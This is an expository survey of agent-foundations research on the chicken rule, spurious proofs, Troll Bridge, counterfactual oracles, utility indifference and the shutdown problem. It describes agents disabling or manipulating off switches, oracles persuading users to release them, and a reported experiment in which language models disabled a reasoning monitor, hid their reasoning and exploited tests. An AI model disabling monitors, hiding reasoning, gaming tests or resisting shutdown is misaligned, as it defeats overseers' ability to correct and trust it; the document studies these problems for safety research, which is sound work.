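### The chicken rule

As a remedy, Vladimir Nesov proposed that before comparing utilities, the agent should check each action in turn and immediately take any that PA proves it will not take. Researchers call this the *chicken rule*, or "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

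The rule prevents the proofs that would trigger it:

1. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take the $10.
2. The oracle reports that this proof exists, so the agent takes the $10.
3. PA has then proved something false.
4. If PA is *sound*, meaning that it proves only truths, this can't happen, so there is no such proof.

For the action the agent checks first, the argument requires only that PA is *consistent*, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. If PA proves that the agent avoids this action, PA can also prove that the proof exists. PA can then prove from the agent's code that the agent takes the action, contradicting the first proof. For later actions, the argument requires PA to be sound, because PA can't rule out that the rule has already made the agent take an earlier action.

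Slepnev shows that an agent with this rule one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. PA can prove from the code of U that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000 and two-boxing to $1,000. If PA also proved that one-boxing leads to $42, the two results would together imply that the agent does not one-box, and the rule excludes a proof of that. Each action therefore has exactly one provable utility, and the agent picks the action with the higher utility.

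The tradeoff is that the agent can't prove it will one-box, because it would then also have a proof that it won't two-box. Outside observers can predict its choice because they assume PA is sound, which PA can't prove about itself.

### The likeness to infinite reward

The chicken rule resembles the Nirvana trick, which gives an agent infinite reward for contradicting a hard-coded forecast. (This comparison is new.) Both give top priority to an action that contradicts a statement about the agent, and in both the contradiction never occurs.

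| | Infinite reward | Chicken rule |
|---|---|---|
| **What the agent would contradict** | a forecast in the environment | a proof that it avoids an action |
| **What it would do or get** | infinite utility | take the action at once |
| **Why this never happens** | Murphy avoids the wrong forecast | a sound system has no such proof |
| **When the protection fails** | a policy contradicts every forecast in the model | the proof system is unsound |

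The chicken rule doesn't need an agent that assumes the worst, because the soundness of the logic rules out the contradiction. In transparent Newcomb, the Nirvana trick also needs some chance of exposing an error, and the chicken rule does not.

Both agents behave badly when the protection fails. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including, for each action, that the agent does not take it. An agent that used such a system would take the first action it checked, however harmful.

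### Whether anything else would work

In Benson-Tilsen's model, the agent has an ordered list of utilities for each action. It asks the oracle whether PA proves that the action leads to the first utility, then the second, and so on, and records the first one for which PA proves this. It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility. If PA proves that the agent avoids an action, it also proves that the action leads to every utility on the list, so the agent records the first one, which works much like a utility assigned to an impossible history. Otherwise the agent records the true utility.

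Benson-Tilsen proves which action such an agent takes. The table applies that theorem to a new example with two envelopes, one holding $5 and the other $10. The possible utilities are $0, $5 and $10, and the agent takes the right-hand envelope if the recorded utilities tie.

| First utility tried for left | First utility tried for right | Agent gets if the $10 is on the right | Agent gets if the $10 is on the left |
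|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $10 | $5 |
| $0 | $10 | $10 | $5 |
| $10 | $0 | $5 | $10 |
| $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| ∞ | ∞ | $10 | $10 |

The first three search orders succeed only if the money is in the right place. The last two always succeed, and Benson-Tilsen proves that a list can do so only if it begins with infinity or the highest possible utility. Beginning with infinity amounts to the chicken rule, because the agent gives infinite utility to any action it has proved it won't take. The highest possible utility works just as well here because a proof either exists or doesn't. In Newcomb-like problems, by contrast, a maximal reward sometimes fails because the agent has only a small chance of receiving it.

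Benson-Tilsen's claim that "Playing chicken with the universe is the only way to win" holds only for this simple class of agents. These agents have a halting oracle, know the order of their own search, and live in a deterministic world whose payoff depends only on what they do. Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unattractive even for them, because it makes an agent sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the rule. Benson-Tilsen treats the result as a small piece of evidence that an agent able to see every logical consequence of its beliefs may be unable to avoid a rule like this one.

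### Agents without an explicit rule

Later versions use *provability logic*, which has a symbol for "it is provable that", and leave out the chicken rule. Soares and Fallenstein describe one such agent, which starts with the best outcome and checks, for each action, whether PA proves that the action leads to that outcome. It takes the first action that passes. If none does, it moves on to the next-best outcome.

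Suppose two identical agents play a prisoner's dilemma. An agent gets 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Each agent first looks for an action that provably leads to 3 and finds none, because its opponent always makes the same choice. It then finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, and cooperates.

The order of the search has the same effect as the chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent would not cooperate, it would also prove that cooperating leads to 3. The agent would then cooperate at the first step, contradicting the proof that it would not. This matches the table row where both lists begin with $10.

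The method protects an agent only when the agent reasons about itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs "low", in a problem where "high" is worth 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. If someone uses the procedure to find the best action open to this program, and the procedure checks "medium" before "high", it recommends "medium". PA proves that the program never outputs "medium", so it also proves that "medium" leads to 3. The program doesn't respond to that proof by outputting "medium", as an agent using the procedure on itself would.

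Without the explicit rule, an agent may also be able to prove that it avoids an inferior action. *Third-person counterfactuals* notes that its proofs may then not show what that action would have led to. In that case the agent can still choose well, but an observer can't use its proofs to learn the outcome of the action it rejected.

### Proofs from a malicious source

An agent that trusts every valid proof is vulnerable to whoever supplies the proofs. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, the world pays $5 for action 1 and $10 for any other action. A separate program sends the agent a proof. If the agent verifies that the proof shows some action to be at least as good as every alternative, it takes that action.

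A malicious searcher looks only for a proof that action 1 leads to $5 and every other action to $5 or less. If it found one, the agent would take action 1, and the proved statement would be true because the agent takes no other action. Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists, so the searcher finds it and the agent loses $5. The proof is valid, so checking it more carefully would not help.

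*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes the general attack. If an agent does whatever a proof shows it will do, an adversary can use Löb's theorem to make it take any action the adversary chooses. Proofs of two different actions can't both exist for the same agent and proof searcher, but an adversary who builds the searcher can choose which proof it looks for. The agent can defend against this by being willing to defy a proof about itself. The chicken rule provides this willingness if the agent applies it before accepting outside proofs. The searcher's proof, together with the world's code, implies that the agent does not take any other action, so no such proof exists when the rule is in place.

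A spurious proof can mislead an agent even if nobody designed the proof search to find it first. Suppose the $10 branch of the world contains a long calculation. A non-spurious proof has to work through the calculation, but the spurious proof can skip it. A designer might make the agent start with actions that probably have short proofs. This seems a reasonable way to save time, but it may lead the agent to the spurious proof first. If the long branch paid $0 instead, the agent might take the right action because of the spurious proof, and its success would hide the fault.

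### Contradictions about something other than the action

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that there is a way around the rule. Suppose an agent always pictures a number just before choosing it, and at no other time. Brain scans prove that it will picture 5. If it chose 10, it would first picture 10, which contradicts the scans. One could derive any utility for choosing 10 from this contradiction, apparently without first proving that the agent will not choose it. A perfect predictor raises the same problem if one can prove from scans and the predictor's design that the predictor will foresee 5.

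This objection fails for an agent with an oracle. Its two premises are that the agent will picture only 5 and that choosing 10 would make it picture 10. Together they imply that the agent does not choose 10. If PA proved both premises, it would also prove this conclusion, and the chicken rule would make the agent choose 10. PA therefore can't prove both. The order of derivation doesn't matter, because the oracle reports whether a proof exists at all.

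The objection is stronger against an agent with limited time to search, because it might derive a contradiction about the picture, and a false utility from that, before finding the proof about its action. The post also makes the broader complaint that the rule is a "hack" because it removes one kind of contradiction without explaining how to construct a counterfactual. Benja Fallenstein's example supports this complaint, since the agent in it reasons correctly from its proofs and still makes the worse choice.

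### Counterfactuals that pass through the rule

In Fallenstein's problem, the payoff depends on what PA proves about the agent:

- Action 1 pays $10 if PA does not prove that the agent avoids action 1.
- Action 1 pays $0 if PA does prove this.
- Action 2 pays $5.

If PA is sound, an agent that takes action 1 receives $10, because PA can't have proved that the agent would do otherwise. A program that always outputs action 1 gets the $10, but the agent that starts its search with the best outcome takes action 2 and gets $5.

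The agent does so because PA proves that action 1 leads to $0:

1. Suppose there is a proof that action 1 leads to $0, and suppose the agent takes action 1.
2. The agent can always prove that action 2 leads to $5, so it takes action 1 only if it has found a proof that action 1 leads to $10 or $5.
3. Action 1 can't lead to two different payoffs. The two proofs together prove that the agent does not take action 1.
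4. By the rules of the problem, action 1 then pays $0.
5. A proof that action 1 leads to $0 would therefore make the statement true, so by Löb's theorem PA proves it.

The problem comes from the histories the agent considers. When it evaluates action 1, it in effect considers every model of PA in which it takes that action, because PA proves a statement only if the statement holds in every model. PA's axioms describe the ordinary whole numbers, but they also fit other structures, called nonstandard models. In some of these, the statement "there is a proof that the agent avoids action 1" is true even though nobody could write the proof down.

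In all of those models, the agent takes action 1 *because* there is supposedly a proof that it won't. It can take the action only because of the chicken rule, which is built into the order of the search here. The agent therefore judges action 1 only by histories in which the rule has fired, and this problem pays $0 in exactly those histories. Similarly, the agent in the cosmic ray problem judges the right-hand path only by histories in which its hardware is damaged.

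The example is artificial, and an agent that uses a stronger proof system than PA can solve it, but one can write the same problem for the stronger system. Fallenstein was also concerned that the agent gets no warning. In a problem that rewards an action only if PA is consistent, the agent finds no proof about that action's payoff, so it can at least tell that it lacks information. In this example, it proves exactly one payoff for each action, but the payoff it proves for action 1 is not the one it would get by taking that action.

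The agent would have received $10 if it had taken action 1, even if the problem is arguably unfair because the payoff depends on proofs about the agent as well as its action.

### From proofs to probabilities

An agent that uses probabilities can follow a similar rule by taking any action to which it assigns probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that this may raise the probability only to an infinitesimal, under at least one way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. A stronger rule is to take any action whose probability falls below some small ε. Demski and Garrabrant connect this to *epsilon-exploration*, in which a learning agent occasionally tries each action. They suggest that an agent can explore well by doing something else whenever it is too sure what it will do.

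Unlike the original chicken rule, exploration does happen, so it has costs. The agent can also learn the wrong lesson from it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. An occasional random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer can't foresee it or doesn't think a single anomaly matters. The agent could then learn that stealing pays. If it adopted a policy of stealing, the interviewer would see that in the code and not hire it.

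### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a problem in which the chicken rule works against the agent, and Abram Demski has explained it through a story called *Troll Bridge*. An agent can cross a bridge to get 10, or stay where it is and get 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent.

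PA is in fact consistent, so crossing is safe. Suppose the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing leads to 10. It stays where it is, because PA proves that crossing leads to −10:

1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent must have found a proof that crossing leads to 10.
3. The two proofs together prove that the agent does not cross. But PA can also verify that the agent found the second proof, and so prove that it does cross.
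4. PA is therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.
5. A proof that crossing leads to −10 would thus make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves it.

Staying put is defensible in this version. The bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and a consistent PA can't prove its own consistency, so an agent that requires proof has no grounds for crossing. Its certainty that the bridge would explode is harder to defend, because it reasons as if stepping onto the bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

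The version with probabilities produces a plainly bad choice. The agent crosses if it assigns crossing a probability of zero, and stays if it assigns staying a probability of zero. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if the two actions tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the zero-probability rule.

Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10. It is then certain that crossing leads to −10, so it prefers to stay. If it crosses anyway, it can only be because of the zero-probability rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. A proof that crossing leads to −10 would therefore again make its own conclusion true, so by Löb's theorem the conclusion is provable, and the agent stays.

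An agent that weighed the risk would cross. If it thought there was a 1% chance of crossing for the bad reason, crossing would have an expected utility of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. The proof instead makes the agent certain that crossing leads to the explosion. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion had a utility of −0.000001, because it compares that certain loss with 0 and gives no weight to the 10 for crossing safely.

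Random exploration does not solve the problem if the troll also treats exploring as a bad reason to cross. Demski describes a learning agent that gradually assigns better probabilities to mathematical statements. It might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then discover the proof and stop. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which does no logical reasoning, may avoid this if it starts out optimistic about the bridge, because it crosses, gets 10 and keeps crossing. A pessimistic one may cross only when exploring and get blown up each time.

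Without the chicken rule, an agent may refuse the $10 because of a spurious proof, but the rule may lead it to refuse to cross a safe bridge. Demski considers spurious proofs the much more common problem, so dropping the rule without a replacement would make matters worse.

### Whether the agent's reasoning is wrong

Some readers find the reasoning at the bridge sensible. An observer who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge *should* conclude that its logic was inconsistent and expect an explosion. But that inference may not be appropriate for an agent deciding whether to step onto the bridge.

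Demski compares this reasoning to that of a chess player who sees that moving the queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only bad players put their queen in danger, that a bad player would play the rest of the sequence badly, and that the move is therefore a mistake. The player assumes the move is bad in order to predict the later errors, then uses those errors to conclude that it is bad.

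Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a more precise diagnosis. In its example, the risky action is worth 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if not, and the alternative is worth 5. The argument starts from the action and infers that the agent's proof search must have succeeded, which is logically valid but goes from effect to cause. Causal decision theory avoids such inferences by cutting the links between an action and its causes before working out the action's consequences. Eisenstat notes that nobody has a good way to do the same for logical facts.

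Scott Garrabrant had hoped that proof length could distinguish real counterfactuals from spurious ones, with the real consequence having the much shorter proof. Eisenstat's example counts against this too. If the agent searches only for proofs up to length n, the length of the misleading proof against the risky action grows only as the logarithm of n. Any proof that the action yields 10 must be longer than n, since the agent would otherwise find it and take the action. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* presented a revised version of the idea, but Eisenstat found a counterexample to that version too.

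## Utility that counts only if a near-impossible event occurs

Designers sometimes want an agent to act as if a false claim about the outside world were true. They might want a forecasting program to answer as if nobody would read its answer, or a robot to work as if nobody would press its off switch. Giving the agent a false belief is unreliable, because a capable agent will probably discover the truth. Designers can instead leave the agent's beliefs accurate and change its utilities, so that its choices affect its utility only in the rare histories where the claim is true.

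These histories are possible, unlike inconsistent ones, so an ordinary agent that maximizes expected utility can weigh them by their probabilities. The approach therefore does not need the worst-case rule.

### Acting as if the event were certain

Let E be the rare event and u the agent's original utility function. The designer gives the agent u in histories where E occurs and 0 in all others. Write u_E(π) for the average of u over the histories in which E occurs when the agent follows policy π. The expected utility of π is then

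EU(π) = P(E | π) × u_E(π)

If every policy gives E the same probability p, the value of policy π is p × u_E(π). Since p scales every policy's value equally, the agent picks the policy with the highest u_E(π), as it would if it were certain of E. This holds for any p above zero, however small.

The value outside E need not be 0. With any constant c in its place,

EU(π) = c + P(E | π) × (u_E(π) − c)

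and c has no effect on the choice while P(E | π) is fixed.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) prove this equivalence in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* and call the result *effective disbelief*, because the agent acts as if E were certain to occur. They call an event *unriggable* if the agent's policy can't change its probability.

### A one-in-a-million event

Suppose an agent runs a factory that is waiting for a truckload of parts. A random device picks a six-digit number, and the truck turns back only if the number is 000000. The agent can make its own parts or wait for the truck. The designer wants it to plan without the truck, so its utility counts only if the truck turns back. (This example and the later calculations that use it are new.)

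| Action | Utility if the truck arrives | Utility if it turns back | Ordinary expected utility | Expected utility if only turning back counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make parts | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0.00006 |
| Wait | 100 | 40 | 99.99994 | 0.00004 |

The modified agent makes parts when an ordinary agent would wait for the truck. Because the truck almost always arrives, this choice almost always leaves the factory with 60 instead of 100.

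Now suppose that waiting also lets the agent alter the device so that 000001 turns the truck back too. This doubles the probability of E, so waiting is worth 0.000002 × 40 = 0.00008, and the agent now waits. The probability rises by only one in a million, but the agent's choice depends on the ratio between the old and new probabilities. Doubling the probability is enough to make the agent wait whenever making parts is worth less than twice as much as waiting, given E. If waiting were worth only 25 given E, the agent would still make parts, because 2 × 25 is less than 60.

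The constant c matters once the agent can affect E. Waiting and altering the device is better if 2 × (40 − c) exceeds 60 − c, that is, if c is below 20. With c at 30, the agent would therefore keep making parts. But if c were 100, the agent would lose utility whenever the truck turned back, so it would have a reason to make E even rarer.

In designs that give infinite reward for a contradiction, the reward has to make up for the small chance of receiving it, and no finite reward is large enough for every error rate. Here the size of u doesn't matter as long as nothing else affects the agent's utility, because multiplying u by 1,000 multiplies the value of every option by 1,000. But if the electricity used to make parts also reduced utility by 0.001 in every history, the agent would wait, because the two actions differ by only 0.00002. The designer would have to multiply u by more than 50,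 or stop counting electricity when the truck arrives.

### False thermodynamic miracles

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, looked for an event that even a very capable AI could neither cause nor prevent. In his example, a signal travels down a wire through a noisy gas. The signal will almost certainly get through, but the random motion of the gas molecules has a tiny chance of replacing it with another signal. Armstrong called such a coincidence a *thermodynamic miracle*.

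The signal is a 100-digit binary code that switches on a second AI. Any other code makes the second AI erase itself. The designers send the correct code. The first AI's utility is constant unless the gas overwrites that code.

1. Before the code arrives, the first AI knows that the second will almost certainly switch on. But its actions affect its utility only if the gas overwrites the code. The new code would then be random, with about one chance in 10³⁰ of being correct, so the first AI plans as if the second will stay off.
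2. The correct code arrives, as everyone expected. The only remaining history that matters to the first AI is one in which the gas replaced the code with an identical one.
3. In that history the second AI is on, so the first AI abandons its earlier plan and adapts.

The miracle is "false" because the designers know that the signal got through, while the AI acts as if the gas had reproduced it by chance. No observation can stop the AI from acting this way, because the two histories look the same. The AI knows in advance that it will almost certainly abandon its plan, but it makes the plan anyway because its actions have no effect on its utility in nearly all the histories where it has to change course.

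Armstrong also sketched a version in which a predictor replaces the gas. The predictor works out what probability the AI gives each of the 2¹⁰⁰ codes and sends the least likely one, or the first in order if there is a tie. If the AI raises its probability for a code, the predictor becomes less likely to send that code, so the AI seems bound to give all the codes equal probability. The designers can then foresee that the predictor will send the first code, 100 zeros, although the AI can't consider it more likely than any other. Armstrong thought the physical version was safer, because the AI might evade the computational restrictions or spread its probabilities unevenly.

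### Counterfactual oracles

An *oracle* is an AI that can act only by answering questions. If it earns reward for accuracy, it may give an answer that makes itself come true, or one that persuades its users to release it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle*, which earns reward only when nobody reads its answer.

Usually, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of 0 and then shows the answer to the users. Occasionally, at random, it hides the answer from everyone. This is an *erasure event*. An automatic checker then waits for the real outcome and scores the answer. The oracle's reward is

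R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity the users asked about, and o is the answer. S is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that the oracle gets the highest average score by reporting the expected value of F. One such rule is −(F − o)². The best answer is therefore the expected value of F *given that nobody reads the answer*, which is the constraint the designers want to encode. An answer that would help the oracle escape earns nothing, because the oracle receives no reward when people read what it wrote.

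Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, a company's profit was a fixed number from 0 to 25. If the prediction was public, the profit was 70% of that number plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, the results are as follows (the second row is a new calculation):

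| When the oracle earns its reward | Best prediction | Profit once the prediction is public |
|---|---|---|
| Only when the answer is unread | 6 | 7.8 |
| Only when the answer is read | 10.5 | 10.5 |

The second oracle is accurate because its own prediction raises the profit, while the first is accurate only about the world in which nobody reads its prediction. In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for public ones. This limitation is a drawback for an investor, who would want to know that the profit will be 7.8, but not for an engineer who asks whether a bridge will collapse and wants to know what would happen without the warning.

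The design works only under several conditions:

- The oracle must not be able to influence the checker. Otherwise it could gain reward by wireheading instead of answering well.
- The erased answer must stay unread. If someone secretly reads it and the checker still scores it, the oracle again has a reason to manipulate its reader.
- The checker must be able to find out the right answer after an erasure. An oracle can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if someone tests the treatment even when the prediction has been erased.
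- Users must not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict what will happen when people read the *second* answer.

Erasures also have to happen often enough for the oracle to learn from them, so they can't be as rare as a thermodynamic miracle. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning, so the real system never has to hide an answer.

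### Compensating rewards

An erasure can be random, but people decide when to press an off switch, and an agent may be able to influence them. *Utility indifference*, which Armstrong introduced in 2010, is a way to remove the agent's reason to influence them. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as combining two utility functions with a switch between them. The agent should want to keep the switch working, but should not want to prevent people from using it or cause them to use it.

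Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, first consider a fixed payoff for shutting down. Suppose an agent's work is worth 10 if it keeps running, and its programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. For a cost of 1, the agent can disable the button or press it itself. (The numbers are illustrative.)

| Payoff for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Press it |
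|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **9** | −1 |
| 10 | **10** | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | **19** |

The agent leaves the button alone only if the payoff is between 8 and 12, and this range shrinks as manipulation becomes easier. The right payoff can also change. If the agent wins a lottery and its future work becomes worth 100, a payoff of 10 is far too low. *a pedagogical guide to corrigibility* points out that results like these follow from basic reasoning about expected value and don't depend on anything peculiar to off switches.

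Soares and colleagues therefore examine a payment that adjusts to the agent's situation. Let U_N be the utility function for normal work and U_S the one for shutting down. If the programmers press the button after the agent takes action a, the agent receives U_S plus

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

where E[ ] stands for an expected value. The first term pays the agent what it would have expected without a press. The second cancels what it expects to gain from shutting down. The agent's expected utility is then E[U_N | not pressed, a] whether or not anyone presses the button, so it will not pay even a cent to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down when the time comes, because by then f(a) is fixed and only U_S depends on what it does next.

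This is the earlier formula with the constant c replaced by u_E(π), where E is the event that nobody presses the button. The term containing P(E | π) disappears, leaving u_E(π). The agent again acts as if E were certain, but this time E can be an event that the agent can affect.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a naive form of compensation that gives the agent the utility it would expect from the moment it reaches the button. An agent that expects more utility from a route that avoids the button altogether still has a reason to take that route. The suggested alternative is to give the agent the utility it would have expected if it had avoided shutdown.

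### A robot that hands out wristbands

Armstrong and O'Rourke apply both methods to a robot at a concert. At the door, the robot decides which customers get a wristband showing that they are old enough to drink. Half the customers are old enough, and appearance correctly indicates whether a customer is old enough two thirds of the time. In 1% of cases, a person checks the customer's age afterwards, corrects any mistake and penalizes the robot by 1 for it. Later the robot works at the bar, where it gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without.

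The robot earns an average of 0.497 per customer if it gives wristbands only to customers who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone. It therefore gives everyone a wristband to sell more drinks.

One remedy is to count the robot's rewards only when a person checks the customer's age. In those cases the customer ends up with the correct wristband whatever the robot did, so handing out extra wristbands only brings fines. When there is a check, judging by appearance is worth −1/3 + 1/2 = 1/6, and giving everyone a wristband is worth −1/2 + 1/2 = 0. (These two figures are new.) The robot therefore acts as if someone were always checking, although checks happen only 1% of the time.

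The other remedy is to give the robot a *corrective reward* when it moves from the door to the bar. This reward cancels the income the robot expects from drinks, so that income can't influence its decisions at the door. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the robot would neither gain nor lose by deleting the correction, so it has no reason to protect it. They suggest cancelling slightly less than the full amount, which would probably leave the robot's behavior unchanged.

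### Arranging for good news

Compensation makes the agent indifferent to how often someone presses the button, but not to when. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin that gives the agent a utility of 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch the coin, or it can build an arm that presses the agent's off switch if the coin lands tails.

If the agent watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, although this doesn't make heads more likely and causes the agent to shut down half the time.

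Fallenstein pointed out that an agent could buy a lottery ticket and build a device that shuts it down unless the ticket wins. The agent would then value the plan as if it were certain to win. Yudkowsky calls this apparent power an "infinite improbability drive". An agent that can't reach its own switch might instead threaten to do something destructive after any bad news, so that its programmers would press the switch for it.

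Fixing the probability of E does not prevent this. Suppose the factory agent replaces the random device with one that turns the truck back exactly when the agent's one-in-a-million lottery ticket wins. The truck turns back as rarely as before, but now the agent is rich whenever it does. E must therefore be independent of everything the agent can arrange. Fallenstein examined a version of indifference that uses an independent random event and found no way to build an improbability drive in it, but did not prove that it was impossible.

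Soares and colleagues compare the fault to evidential decision theory, because the agent treats an unpressed button as evidence that the coin landed well. They suggest that asking what *would* happen if nobody could press the button, instead of conditioning on the button staying unpressed, might fix the fault.

### Bets and false promises

An agent that acts as if E were certain will also bet on it. The factory agent would pay almost 10 for a ticket that pays 10 if the truck turns back, although the ticket's fair price is 0.00001. The seller doesn't need to be able to pay the 10, because the truck almost never turns back.

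Independence does not solve this problem. In the version Fallenstein examined, pressing the button works unless a very rare random fault blocks the signal, and the agent acts as if the fault always blocks it. Fallenstein imagines the agent arranging for someone to press the button, then betting everything it owns, at ten-to-one odds, that the signal will fail. A businessperson who knows how rare the fault is would gladly accept the bet.

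Armstrong and O'Rourke use this willingness to bet to explain effective disbelief. An agent whose reward is fixed whenever a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, as would an agent that is sure of tails. On this view, the bets are part of what the designer asked for. Such betting is acceptable for an oracle that can only report a number, but much less so for an agent that controls money.

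Lies about the *probability* of E are more dangerous. Suppose a stranger offers to make the truck turn back in exchange for some of the factory's output, and the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the stranger can do it. That is about a thousand times the usual probability of E, and the agent would give up as much as 59.94 of the 60 units it expects from making parts. So the agent has to be sure that nobody, including itself, can influence E. Armstrong tries to find such an event by using random molecular motion.

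### Neglecting what usually happens

Only histories with E affect the agent's choices, so it has no reason to prepare for the others. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes software for heavy construction machinery. The agent could make the machines stop safely when someone presses its off switch. The compensation doesn't prevent the damage the machines would cause after a shutdown, but it offsets that damage in the agent's calculations, however great the damage is. The agent therefore won't add the safe stop if doing so would reduce its utility from normal work at all.

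Soares and colleagues regard this as harder to fix than the coin problem, because it follows from the balancing that makes the agent indifferent. An agent that behaves exactly as if nobody will press the button can't spend effort preparing for a press.

People in rare histories may also react badly to the unlikely events that occur there. In *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, a three-sided die decides what happens to a button. There is a tiny probability that a hidden mechanism stops the button from going down, and an equal probability that the mechanism presses it automatically. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent's utility counts only in the two rare cases, where pushing or guarding the button makes no difference, so the agent has no reason to do either.

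But if people push the button and it doesn't move, they may try to stop the agent some other way, such as with bombs. That would happen in one of the few cases the agent cares about, so the agent has a reason to prevent it in advance, perhaps by manipulating people. The designers could promise not to use bombs if the button fails, but according to the post, this is brittle and unrealistic. Armstrong had also warned that designers must consider how people would respond to a real thermodynamic miracle, because the AI certainly will consider this.

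*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) raises a similar objection to agents that ignore their influence on how long they will run. These agents do as well as they can for each possible length and choose between the lengths at random. Thorstad compares them to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying their taxes whether or not they go to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 99, such an agent averages 50 coins, while an ordinary agent collects 99. The researchers who trained these agents acknowledge the loss, which Thorstad considers a lot to give up for safety when the evidence that agents will resist shutdown in a catastrophe is still weak.

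### Predicting a refusal that never happens

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, criticizes the same agents for treating a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed. Hudson's alternative does not depend on a rare event. The agent gets a free option to refuse any shutdown or change of goal that its developers request. For each action, it then receives

(predicted value of the action if the agent refuses all updates) + (a small bonus δ if it accepts them)

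The prediction uses the agent's original goal, and the agent maximizes only this immediate reward. Since the agent loses nothing by refusing, spending effort to block requests does not raise the prediction. The bonus then makes accepting better than refusing. The agent takes the actions that would be best if it could never be shut down, and shuts down when asked.

This avoids the coin problem. If the agent builds the arm and the coin lands tails, the prediction is calculated as if the agent refuses the shutdown and is left with tails. Building the arm is therefore worth no more than watching, so the agent doesn't build it. The bad bets remain, because the agent would still stake almost anything on never being shut down. Both conclusions come from applying Hudson's formula to the earlier examples. Hudson adds a separate penalty for creating machines or programs that resist updates, but this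 assumes that the designer already knows which actions would create them.

Hudson tested the idea on three language models, using programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The models knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. These are the average results when the models also knew how to disable the monitor:

| Goal in the prompt | Disabled the monitor | Tried to hide their reasoning | Exploited the tests |
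|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 73.4% | 17.3% | 87.0% |
| Hudson's version of that goal | 1.0% | 0.1% | 92.2% |

The models kept cheating, as expected, because the method changes how an agent responds to shutdown but not its original goal. The prompt told them which goal to pursue, so the result shows that they can follow such a goal but not that they would acquire it through training. Hudson did train agents on the modified reward in two simple grid worlds. In the first, shutdown requests could come through a channel the designers had approved or one they had not. The agents usually disabled only the unapproved channel and accepted any request from the approved one on the way to their target. Agents trained by the other methods almost never did this. In the second, a large reward for accepting updates worked nearly as well, but agents trained with it sometimes passed up useful work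 to trigger an update.
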